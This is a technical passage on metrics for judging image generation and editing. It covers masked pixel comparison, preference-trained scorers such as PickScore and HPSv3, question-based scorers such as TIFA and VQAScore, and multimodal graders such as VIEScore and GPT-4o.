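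### Measuring what should not have changed

Image similarity works best when it covers only the part of the picture that should stay the same. If a mask m is 1 inside the area to edit and 0 elsewhere, the average change outside it is

Σ(1 − m)|a − b| / Σ(1 − m),

where a and b are matching pixels in the source and the result. In the street example, recolouring the car contributes 0.02 to the ordinary L1 and the missing window only 0.002, so the window is easy to overlook. With a mask around the car, the recolouring no longer counts, and the window raises the score from 0 to about 0.0021. MagicBrush includes a mask for each edit, so it could support this kind of check.

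An unchanged photograph gets a perfect score outside the mask, so another judge has to check that the requested edit was made. Some changes outside the mask are also correct. When InstructPix2Pix added boats to a photograph of a lake, it added ripples to the water, and when it added a city skyline, it added a reflection. If the mask were drawn tightly around the boats, the ripples would lower the score. The method also doesn't help with a request for a snowy night, where almost nothing should stay the same.

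A pixel comparison such as L1 distance can catch small local edits that a multimodal grader misses. Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4o and similar models sometimes judged the source and edited images to be identical when a small patch had changed. L1 would register that change, but it doesn't measure whether the user asked for it.

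## Scorers trained on human choices and scorers that ask questions

CLIPScore, CLIP-I and the DINO score use models that were not trained on people's opinions of generated images. Preference-trained scorers add that training. Question-answering scorers don't need human choices because they only ask a vision-language model questions about the image. Their weaknesses are nearly the opposite of those of preference-trained scorers.

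### Turning a choice into a loss

Suppose someone types a prompt, sees two images and picks one. The scorer computes a number for each image, s₁ and s₂, from the image and the prompt. The softmax function turns the two numbers into a predicted probability that the person picks the first image:

p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and p̂₂ = 1 − p̂₁.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

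L = p₁(log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log p̂₂),

where (p₁, p₂) is (1, 0) if the person picked the first image and (0, 1) if they picked the second. A term with p = 0 counts as zero, so for a clear choice the loss is just

L = −log p̂(winner) = log(1 + exp(s(loser) − s(winner))).

If two images score 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked it and 1.31 if they picked the other. Training then raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's, with a stronger adjustment when the model gave that choice a lower probability. PickScore also learns from ties, which it represents as (0.5, 0.5). The loss for a tie is 0.12 with these scores and zero only when the scores are equal.

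This is the Bradley-Terry model that arenas use, with exp(s) as the strength. But a scorer computes the strength of a single image from its pixels and prompt, so it can judge images that nobody has voted on. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all minimise this loss, although their papers write it differently. These scorers differ mainly in their data, raters and base model.

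### How Pick-a-Pic collected its choices

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, wanted choices from people who were making images for themselves. They built a free-to-use web app that works like this:

1. The user writes a prompt and gets two images.
2. The user picks one or declares a tie.
3. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt.

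The team invited users through social media, made them log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and banned people who voted implausibly fast. In trials, raters agreed more when they judged pairs of images with a tie option than when they judged pairs without one or sets of four.

PickScore was trained on 583,747 of these choices, made by 4,375 users on 37,523 prompts. Many of the choices are similar, because a winning image stays on screen and can appear in many pairs in a row, and because some users kept one prompt for a long time. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35% of the choices involve prompts that occur more than 50 times, which make up under 5% of all prompts. Kirstain and colleagues compensated by weighting each choice in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs.

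On 500 held-out choices, PickScore scored 70.5% and human experts 68.0%. Random guessing would score 56.8%, because a tie on one side earned half a point. Kirstain and colleagues call this result superhuman, but the lead is probably within the margin of error for 500 choices. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, guessing what a stranger had wanted from a short prompt. PickScore therefore predicts a user's choice about as well as another person who doesn't know what the user had in mind.

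### Four scorers compared

| Scorer | Choices used | Who chose | Images | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs, including test pairs | Trained annotators, who ranked 4 to 9 images per prompt | Stable Diffusion | BLIP |
| PickScore | 583,747 | Users of the Pick-a-Pic app | Stable Diffusion and its variants | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| HPSv2 | 645,090 | Contractors, who ranked 4 images per prompt | Four generators and ordinary photographs | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
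| HPSv3 | About 1.5 million | Mostly annotators, 9 to 19 per pair in the new data | Many generators and high-quality photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B |

These totals are not directly comparable. Ranking four images yields six pairs, so HPSv2's 645,090 choices come from 107,515 rankings, each by a single person. Its whole team had 57 members. HPSv3's total includes 350,000 choices from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPSv2's data and 120,000 from ImageReward's, so HPSv3 was trained partly on the same human preferences as the older scorers.

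Of the new pairs, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where the annotators' choice had a confidence above 95%. This filter removes careless votes, but also pairs on which careful people disagree.

The prompts differ too. ImageReward's come from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a digital art site. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove such words from HPSv2's prompts, because a generator trained on other data may not respond to them and because raters found contradictory styles confusing.

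### What the base model contributes

Like CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 reduce the image to one embedding and the prompt to another, then take their dot product. HPSv2 also has CLIP's limits on prompt length and image size, which fine-tuning cannot remove.

Some of CLIP's original scoring behaviour may also remain after training on human choices. VQGAN+CLIP, an old generator, builds a picture by repeatedly increasing its CLIP similarity to the prompt. On pairs that set a VQGAN+CLIP image against one from VQ-Diffusion, another old generator, HPSv2's choices matched people's only 51.5% of the time, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time.

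ImageReward uses BLIP, a vision-language model whose text network can use the image while it processes the prompt. When both models were trained on the same roughly 8,000 prompts, BLIP predicted 65.1% of human choices, a modest gain over CLIP's 63.0%.

HPSv3 uses a much larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and larger images. Ma and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of the model from that of the data. On their own test pairs, CLIP trained on the new data reached 63.5%, Qwen2-VL-7B trained on any one of the older datasets reached between 63.4% and 66.6%, and Qwen2-VL-7B trained on the new data reached 76.9%. Neither the larger model nor the new data helped much alone, at least on test images from the same collection as the new training data. A smaller version of Qwen2-VL reached only 66.3% with the new data and did worse than CLIP on the three older test sets, so the model's size matters more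 than its type.

HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is. It predicts a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single number, and averages the predicted probability over the possible scores:

P(first wins) = ∬ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁; μ₁, σ₁) N(r₂; μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂,

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the means differ by 2 and there is no uncertainty, the first image has an 88% chance. If both spreads are 1, its chance falls to about 82%. A mistaken label on a hard pair then does less damage, because the model can raise σ instead of forcing the scores apart. The gain was small: 0.6 points on the new test and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

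### Tastes that came from the instructions

For three of these scorers, the raters had written instructions to rank an attractive image above an accurate one, so when these scorers do the same, it doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) told annotators that for most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness matter more than matching the prompt. An image could still win on its match with the prompt, but only if it matched clearly better and was just slightly worse in fidelity and harmlessness. HPSv2's guidelines put looks first and used the match with the prompt mainly to separate images of similar appeal. In their example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears but no horns should rank above a blurry, badly formed one. HPSv3's guidelines told raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics,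 and warned them not to consider only the match with the prompt.

Pick-a-Pic's users had no such rule, but their taste was similar. They usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3. This setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the generator, and high values tend to give more vivid pictures. Kirstain and colleagues also had people rank nine versions of three generators on everyday captions. PickScore's win rates for the nine correlated with people's at 0.92. The correlation was −0.90 for FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real photographs as a set. On these captions, people apparently liked pictures that were more vivid than real snapshots.

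PickScore learned this preference. Compared with plain CLIP, it often chose the prettier image, sometimes even when that image matched the prompt less well. HPSv3 may favour polish more strongly, because the photographs at the top of its quality range came largely from Unsplash, a site for high-quality photography, and had already passed an automatic aesthetic filter.

PickScore and HPSv2 don't reflect identical preferences, though. PickScore correctly predicts 70.5% of the human choices in Pick-a-Pic's test set, compared with 63.8% for HPSv2, but on HPSv2's test set it gets 79.8% and HPSv2 gets 83.3%. Both use the same base model, so the difference probably comes from the raters, prompts and images. A developer choosing between them should ask which raters' choices are closer to those of the intended users.

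A single scorer also learns an average of its users' preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer a vivid version of a certain picture and 40% a muted one. The loss is lowest when the vivid version scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Picking the higher-scoring image then gives everyone the vivid version, including the 40% who prefer the muted one. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) addresses this by fitting a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices.

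### Why one number is hard to interpret

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero and can't be compared across scorers. On HPSv2's animation prompts, the average scores of 20 generators ranged from 23.3 to 28.2. On HPSv3, FLUX.1-dev averaged 10.4 and Stable Diffusion 2 averaged −0.2. On ImageReward, the best of six older generators averaged 0.26.

Training also compares only images made from the same prompt, so it does not make scores for different subjects comparable. If the model added five points to every picture of a cat, the loss would not change. Such an offset does not affect comparisons between generators given the same prompts, but it could distort comparisons between subjects. Ma and colleagues report that FLUX.1-dev averages 11.7 on characters and 9.4 on design, but this gap alone does not show that FLUX is weaker at design.

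A low score does not show what went wrong either. For the cat in professor's clothes, melted paws and a missing book title could lower the score by the same amount, though a developer would fix them in different ways. Ma and colleagues list this lack of detail among HPSv3's limitations. They also warn that their prompts give too little coverage to specialised fields such as medicine and science, while HPSv2's give too little to logos and graphic design. A scorer will still score a medical diagram, with no sign that its raters rarely or never judged one.

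### TIFA's generated questions

A question-answering scorer avoids much of this by checking the prompt piece by piece. *TIFA* does so in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt, such as objects, colours and activities. Fifteen hand-made examples show it how.
2. GPT-3 writes two questions for each element. For the "three" in "a photo of three dogs", they are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of answers.
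3. UnifiedQA, a model that sees only text, answers the questions from the prompt. The program discards any question on which it disagrees with GPT-3.
4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image.

The score is the share of correct answers. If aᵢ is the expected answer to question i and âᵢ is the model's answer, then

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

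The prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" shows why the third step is needed. GPT-3 wrote the question "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "ocean" and once with the answer "beach", so even a perfect image would be marked wrong on at least one. After filtering, people judged only 7 of 1,000 questions unreasonable.

On 800 images, TIFA's rank correlation with people's ratings of alignment was 0.60, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA's correlation depended on which model answered the questions, and fell to 0.49 with the weakest of the five tested. People also answered 1,029 of the questions, and the best model, mPLUG, agreed with them 84.5% of the time. Most of mPLUG's unexpected answers were due to faults in the image, and fewer than a quarter were mPLUG's mistakes.

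TIFA asks many questions about each image, which takes about 1.6 seconds per image without batching. Scoring 15,000 images would therefore take nearly seven hours, compared with minutes for CLIPScore. But the answers also show which element is missing. In TIFA's tests, they showed that Stable Diffusion handled colours and materials well but struggled with shapes, counting and spatial relations.

### Questions that depend on other questions

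TIFA counts every question equally, even when one depends on the answer to another. If a prompt asks for a blue car and the picture shows only a blue bicycle, a model should answer no to "Is there a car?" but may still answer yes to "Is the car blue?" The picture would then get half marks even though it has no car. TIFA's human raters, by contrast, had a rule that if an object was missing, its attributes and activities counted as missing too.

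The Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Jaemin Cho and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds this rule into the automatic score. A language model splits the prompt into small yes-or-no questions and records which depend on which. "Is the car blue?" depends on "Is there a car?", and a question about whether the car is next to a house depends on both the car and the house. A question earns credit only if the answers to it and to the questions it depends on, its parents, are all yes:

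score = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = yes] × Π 1[âⱼ = yes], with the product taken over the parents j of question i.

The blue bicycle now gets zero. The method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose analysis of sentences about events inspired the way it divides up a prompt. Its drawback is that one wrong answer can also lower the score on related questions. If the vision-language model overlooks a small car, the image also loses the points for the car's colour and position.

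### The probability of "Yes"

VQAScore does without generated questions. It puts the whole prompt into a single one:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No.").

A vision-language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. VQAScore is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the first word of its answer. The score is continuous, so ties are rare. TIFA, by contrast, gives the same result whether the model is 51% or 99% sure of an answer.

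VQAScore does not need a language model to split the prompt into separate questions, so it cannot miss an element because no question covered it. It can also take into account how the parts of the prompt fit together. But a VQAScore of 0.6 does not show whether the colour, the number of objects or the whole scene lowered the score. Preference scores have the same problem, although VQAScore at least measures only alignment.

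### Averaging over elements

Soft-TIFA combines the separate questions of TIFA with the probabilities of VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues designed it for their test, GenEval 2, whose prompts come from templates. The same templates produce one question for each object, attribute, number or relation, so every element gets a question. If P(aᵢ) is the probability that the vision-language model gives to the right answer, there are two ways to average:

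arithmetic mean = (1/N) Σ P(aᵢ)

geometric mean = (Π P(aᵢ))^(1/N)

For the prompt "three pink pigs" and a picture of four pink pigs, the model might give 0.95 for "pigs", 0.95 for "pink" and 0.10 for "three".

- The arithmetic mean is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10)/3 = 0.67. It estimates how much of the prompt the image got right, here two elements out of three.
- The geometric mean is (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10)^(1/3) = 0.45. It is meant to show whether the image satisfies the whole prompt, so one failure lowers it more.

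If the three answers were independent, the probability that all are right would be their product, 0.09, not their geometric mean. The penalty for a single failure also weakens as prompts get longer. With nine elements at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the geometric mean is still 0.76, although the image is wrong. This probably helps explain why Soft-TIFA overrated Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on whole prompts. On single elements, where it uses the arithmetic mean, Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 82.8%, close to people's 84.4%.

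Kamath and colleagues tested how well each method separates images that people marked as fully right from the rest. These are the AUROC values, in per cent, with four different models answering the questions:

| Model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
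| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

All four methods perform better with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025, than any of them does with GPT-4o. The geometric mean is best with each Qwen model, but VQAScore is slightly better with GPT-4o. Kamath and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o, so it is unclear exactly what its probabilities represent. This might affect Soft-TIFA more, since it combines up to ten probabilities.

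The test suits Soft-TIFA unusually well. Soft-TIFA's questions come from the same templates as the prompts, and its geometric mean resembles the way people judged the images. They counted an image as right only if every element was right, and a low score on any element pulls the geometric mean down sharply. An ordinary user's prompt has no template, so a language model has to write the questions and might omit some or write faulty ones. Soft-TIFA's lead of about two points over VQAScore could easily disappear on such prompts.

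All these methods also depend on what the vision-language model can recognise. For verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", Soft-TIFA gave four recent generators an average of 31%, while people gave them 65%. Splitting the prompt into elements does not help if the model can't tell whether one animal is chasing another.

### What a list of elements leaves out

The questions come from the prompt, so they cover only what the prompt mentions. The cartoon cat with the melted paws would pass every question about the cat, the clothes and the title, because prompts don't normally specify four separate paws. The questions miss ugly colours, odd lighting and dull composition for the same reason. Developers could add a standard question about deformed limbs, but they would have to anticipate each defect, and there is no obvious list of questions for beauty.

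Scorers that ask questions can also miss objects that the prompt didn't mention. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the picture also contains a stray bicycle, the answers to "Is there a dog?" and "Is this a beach?" are still yes. VQAScore might respond to the bicycle because its model processes the picture and the full prompt together, but it might not, since the image still shows a dog on a beach.

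A preference-trained scorer may penalize the melted paws, because its raters saw many deformed images and marked them down. It is less likely to penalize a missing title on an otherwise attractive picture. Researchers who use both kinds of scorer should report the two scores separately. Averaging them would hide which fault an image has, and the weights would be arbitrary because a preference score has no fixed scale.

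## GPT-4o and other multimodal models as graders

A multimodal grader can check for a missing book title or melted paws because researchers can describe in ordinary words what to look for. They don't need to collect human choices between images first, as PickScore required, or turn every element of the prompt into a question, as TIFA does. But the score depends on how they word the instructions, how their program parses the reply, and which version of the model they use.

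### One grading call from start to finish

*VIEScore* is a good example because Ku and colleagues published its full prompts. Suppose an editing model is given the street photograph and the instruction "make the car blue".

1. A program sends the grader the original photograph, the edited one and the instruction. The prompt gives the grader the role of a professional digital artist and warns that the two images may look identical if the edit failed.
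2. The grader returns two semantic consistency scores from 0 to 10. The first is for carrying out the instruction. The second is for restraint, where 10 means a minimal but effective edit and 0 means a completely different scene.
3. In a separate call, the program sends only the edited photograph. The grader returns two perceptual quality scores, one for naturalness, such as believable shadows and distances, and one for freedom from artefacts, such as distortion, watermarks and odd body parts.
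4. Each reply has to be in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a list of scores followed by a short explanation. The program extracts the scores and combines them.

If the consistency scores are α₁, α₂ and so on, and the quality scores are β₁, β₂ and so on, VIEScore combines them by ImagenHub's rule, with a minimum for quality as well:

O = √(min(α₁, α₂, …) × min(β₁, β₂, …)).

Suppose the car is now a convincing blue, but the editor has also repainted the house. The grader might give 9 for the instruction, 3 for restraint, 8 for naturalness and 9 for artefacts. The two minimums are 3 and 8, so O = √24, or about 4.9, while the plain average of the four scores is 7.25. If the editor had left the house alone and scored 8 for restraint, O would be 8.

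Random errors pull the minimum score down. If two scores should both be 8, but each comes out as 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability, the lower averages about 7.6. With three such scores, the lowest averages 7.3. VIEScore uses one consistency score for text-to-image generation and three for combining two given subjects in one picture, so totals from different tasks are not comparable.

A grader also has to return output the program can use. BLIP-2, an older open model, produced the right format but gave every image a score of zero. GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o, refused to assess some images that resembled real people, and Ku and colleagues dropped those from the results. This could distort a comparison, because a generator that makes unusually lifelike people would lose more images than other generators, perhaps including its best ones.

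### VIEScore beside human raters

Ku and colleagues compared VIEScore with the ImagenHub ratings, using several models as the grader. These are the average rank correlations with people's overall scores:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | LLaVA | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image generation | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Editing by text | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
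| Editing inside a marked area | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| New image of a given subject | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Putting a given subject into an image | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Combining several given subjects | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Following a control image | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| All tasks | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

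GPT-4o grades nearly as well as a second human rater on most tasks. It falls furthest behind when grading images that combine several subjects or add a subject to an existing image, where it has to distinguish between several pictures. LLaVA, the best of the open models tested, was nearly useless as a grader.

Oddly, GPT-4o agreed with people less than GPT-4V did on the overall score for text-to-image generation, even though it agreed slightly more on consistency (a correlation of 0.50 against 0.49) and quality (0.25 against 0.24). When the task was to insert a subject into an existing image, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.48 for consistency and 0.37 for quality, but only 0.33 overall. Combining the scores can therefore lose agreement that the separate scores had, so it is worth publishing the sub-scores as well as the total.

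### The first results with GPT-4V

One of the earliest tests of this approach gave much weaker results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, tested GPT-4V on 70 pairs of images, 20 from ImagenHub and 50 from Pick-a-Pic. In single mode, GPT-4V scored each image out of 100, with up to 40 points for relevance to the prompt, 30 for visual clarity and 30 for getting the objects right. The image with the higher score won. In pairwise mode, GPT-4V saw both images and chose one or declared a tie, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed.

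GPT-4V's judgments matched people's on 52.85% of pairs in pairwise mode and 51.43% in single mode, where guessing among three answers would give 33%. Its judgments in the two modes matched on only 41.43% of pairs. With 70 pairs, the first two figures differ by a single pair, and each percentage is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The 41.43% is therefore not clearly better than chance, so GPT-4V's judgments seem to have depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them.

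Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, some of which took a human expert several minutes to judge. On captions, where the worse option contained a planted error such as a wrong colour or number, GPT-4V agreed with people 95% of the time in pairwise mode and 86% in single mode. It was weakest on visual clarity, where it tended to give higher marks than people did.

### One image at a time or two together

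*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question with newer, open models. Each model scored images separately (pointwise) and then chose between two (pairwise), and the study measured how often the model picked the image people preferred.

| Grader | Generation, pointwise | Generation, pairwise | Editing, pointwise | Editing, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
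| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7% | 61.9% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.2% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 73.3% |

Comparing two images directly is easier than scoring each one separately because the grader does not have to apply a numerical scale consistently. The three general models do much better with pairwise comparison, especially on edits. Some of the gain may come from ties, which count against a pointwise grader. UnifiedReward, in the last row, is an exception to the paper's claim that pairwise judging always works better. It had already been trained on human preferences, and on edits it did slightly better when it scored images separately.

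Pairwise verdicts were also more repeatable. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on the same inputs and treated the runs as five raters. On prompts from GEdit-Bench, a set of realistic editing requests, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52 for pointwise judging and 0.66 for pairwise judging, which is still far from perfect agreement for a single model judging the same inputs.

GenArena reports a rank correlation of 0.86 with the LMArena editing leaderboard for pairwise judging, against 0.36 for pointwise scores. This comparison covers only seven editors, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The two methods also used different graders, with Qwen3-VL 8B giving the pairwise verdicts and GPT-4.1 the pointwise scores, most of which came from other teams' papers. The accuracy figures in the table are better evidence because they compare the two methods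 with the same model as grader.

*EditAgent* (2026) reports a similar gain from showing the grader several candidate edits in one call. General models chose correctly 71.7–73.8% of the time when they judged each candidate alone and 85.2–86.1% when they saw the candidates side by side.

The main disadvantage of pairwise comparison is the number of calls it takes. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that scoring G images takes G calls, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2, or twice that if the grader compares each pair in both orders to offset position bias. For 20 generators and 500 prompts, pointwise scoring takes 10,000 calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 190,000.

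Few projects need to compare every pair of generators, though, because a Bradley-Terry model can estimate how two generators compare from the opponents they share. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) match generators with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative, and prioritize pairs they have rarely tested. They find that a new generator's rating usually settles after about 450 images.

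Pairwise verdicts also don't show whether the winner is any good. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for training its reward models on absolute human scores. In its examples, a generator tuned with a reward model trained on these scores made images with finer texture and fewer defects than one tuned with a reward model trained on pairs. This finding is about training data, so it doesn't contradict GenArena, but it does show that absolute scores contain information that pairwise verdicts lack.

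### Whether to allow ties

Li and colleagues also tested letting a pairwise grader answer "tie". With that option, Qwen3-VL 8B answered "tie" on nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear preference. It picked the image people preferred on only 54.9% of those pairs, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose.

Some images are equally good, so GenArena makes the grader choose between them twice, with the order reversed the second time, and records a tie if the choices conflict. A tie then means that the grader's preference was too weak to outweigh the effect of order. Zhang and colleagues used a looser rule for GPT-4V, counting one win and one tie as a win. Two studies with the same grader could therefore report different numbers of ties just because their rules differ.

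### What the grader sees

Showing the grader more images can make its scores agree less with human ratings. When Ku and colleagues included the original image and the instruction in the request for quality scores, GPT-4V's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.23 on text-based edits and from 0.30 to 0.07 on images that combined several subjects. The grader may have lowered its quality scores when the edit was wrong, or confused the images with one another. VIEScore therefore leaves out the source image when scoring quality, but includes it when scoring consistency because the grader needs it to see what the edit changed.

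Adding a worked example to the prompt made the grading worse, although examples usually help language models. With one example, GPT-4o's average correlation for quality dropped from 0.34 to 0.12. In their written explanations, the graders sometimes attributed details from the example picture to the one they were judging.

### Reasoning before or after the score

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can depend only on earlier ones, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. Ku and colleagues describe VIEScore as producing a rationale before the score, but their published template puts the score first, so the explanation can only justify a score already given. It may still help a reader see whether the grader noticed the repainted house, but it is weak evidence of why the image got a 3.

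*SIA* (2026) tests whether an image editor can copy a change from one pair of pictures to another. The grader, Qwen3-VL-32B, first describes the result, so that it judges the picture itself rather than what the instructions said should be there. It then describes each requested change and labels it as an exact match, a partial match or no change. A fixed table assigns a number to each label, because a single overall rating proved noisy and hard to reproduce. Even so, graders sometimes gave a high number to a change they had just labelled as missing.

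Having a grader write out its reasoning before it scores an image does not always improve the grading. When Liang and colleagues had a model freely describe an image's good and bad points before scoring its looks, it became too critical and listed faults that were not there, which lowered the score. For checks on a single fact, some researchers leave out the reasoning altogether. The grader in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) may answer only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", which suits its purpose of answering a large number of small questions while a generator is training.

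### Asking more than once

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a grader that gives an image 82 could as easily have given it 80 or 85. Zhang and colleagues blamed this for the wide spread in GPT-4V's scores. Setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to 0 makes the grader pick the most probable token every time. This makes the score more repeatable, but if the most probable score is wrong, the grader will give it again.

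The alternative is to ask several times and use the spread. To compare the perceptual quality of two images, Wang and colleagues draw several scores for each from a specialised quality model and calculate their means μ and standard deviations σ. In the Thurstone model, a relative of Bradley-Terry, the chance that A is better is

P(A better) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 7.6 and 7.2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A has a 71% chance of being better. If both are 0.1, the chance is 99.8%. The program records a tie when the chance is close to 50%. Repeated sampling multiplies the cost, and like extra human raters, it does nothing about errors that every run shares.

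### General rubrics and checklists

VIEScore uses the same rubric for every image in a task. This is simple, but the grader has to interpret what "follows the prompt perfectly" means for each prompt, such as one asking for a cat in academic dress. A checklist made from the prompt lists the requirements before grading starts. Wang and colleagues give their pairwise grader such a checklist and tell it to ignore beauty and style.

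Liang and colleagues grade each image both against a checklist and as a whole, and report the two scores separately. Their checklists contain nearly 18,000 yes-or-no questions, between 2 and 20 per prompt. The team calculates a score for each prompt before averaging, so that long prompts don't count for more. For the whole-image score, a second grader deducts points for each type of fault and gives a mark from 1 to 10. This score is meant to catch images that pass every question but make no sense as a scene.

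One paper compared seven schemes for grading how good images look, the quality for which a checklist is hardest to write. When a model deducted points by preset rules, it gave a large share of images a 7 or 8, so the scores barely distinguished good generators. Multiple-choice questions gave stable results but lost detail. The paper settled on comparing each image with reference images of known quality. This combines a direct comparison with a fixed scale, though someone has to choose the reference images.

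### Graders that write their own rubrics

In a newer approach, the grader writes the rubric. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang et al., 2026) trained open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to do this for each prompt. The model lists criteria, gives each a weight wᵢ, describes what each score level means, and then gives the two images being compared a score sᵢ from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The image with the higher weighted total, Σ wᵢsᵢ, wins.

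For the professor cat, the rubric might weight the book title at 0.4, the cat and its costume at 0.35, and image quality at 0.25. An image with scores of 4, 3 and 2 gets 3.15. A prettier image with a garbled title and scores of 1, 4 and 4 gets 2.80 and loses. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the prettier image would win by 3.4 to 2.8. The weights can decide which image wins, but readers can see them and object.

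Kan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the training examples. They showed it each pair of images and the human choice, had it write a rubric and scores, and discarded examples whose totals contradicted that choice. Training on these examples, and then for scoring accuracy, raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 66.9% to 72.0% on the text-to-image pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, and from 64.4% to 75.4% on its editing pairs. Most of the gain came from training on the examples. Because Gemini was given the human choice before it wrote each rubric, the model may have learned to produce plausible justifications. Kan and colleagues warn that the model may also have inherited Gemini's biases.

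*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gets a smaller improvement without training the grader. For each of a few labelled pairs, a model writes five rubrics that explain why people preferred one image. A separate check tests whether a grader using each rubric picks the same image. The program revises rubrics that fail, drops those that keep failing, and merges the rest into one. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B by 1.7 to 6.3 points on four tests and reduced position bias. The grader ends up with one merged rubric per task, although the paper describes its rubrics as specific to each prompt.

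Both methods check their rubrics against human choices. *HeroFrame-Bench* (2026), which selects striking frames from films, argues that generated rubrics need this kind of test. A model can easily write criteria that sound sensible but don't predict what people prefer.

### From GPT-4o to its successors

Many benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 relied on GPT-4o, including DreamBench++ and WISE, which tests whether generators can apply knowledge about the world. In ImgEdit-Bench, GPT-4o scores each edit from 1 to 5 on three criteria, according to *Instruction-based Image Editing*. Li and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1 for their pointwise comparison on GEdit-Bench.

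No single model has taken GPT-4o's place in 2026. The editing study *GMO-E²DIT* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro, which scores instruction accuracy, the quality of the edited content and background preservation from 1 to 10. It fixes the order of the images, the temperature and the parsing rules for every editor it compares. Others have moved to open models from the Qwen family:

| Study | Grader | What the grader returns |
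|---|---|---|
| GenArena | Qwen3-VL-32B | The better of two images, in both orders |
| DynT2I-Eval, for alignment | A Qwen3.5 model | The better of two images, with a checklist |
| Liang and colleagues | A fine-tuned Qwen-VL model | Deductions and a mark from 1 to 10 |
| SIA | Qwen3-VL-32B | A label for each requested change |

This would have been impossible with the open models that Ku and colleagues tested, most of which could not follow the instructions. Wang and colleagues checked their Qwen3.5 grader against people on 150 pairs and found exact agreement on 84.7%, counting ties as a separate answer. However, each case included the grader's own decision, and if the annotators could see it, the true agreement may be lower.

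### When the grader changes or disappears

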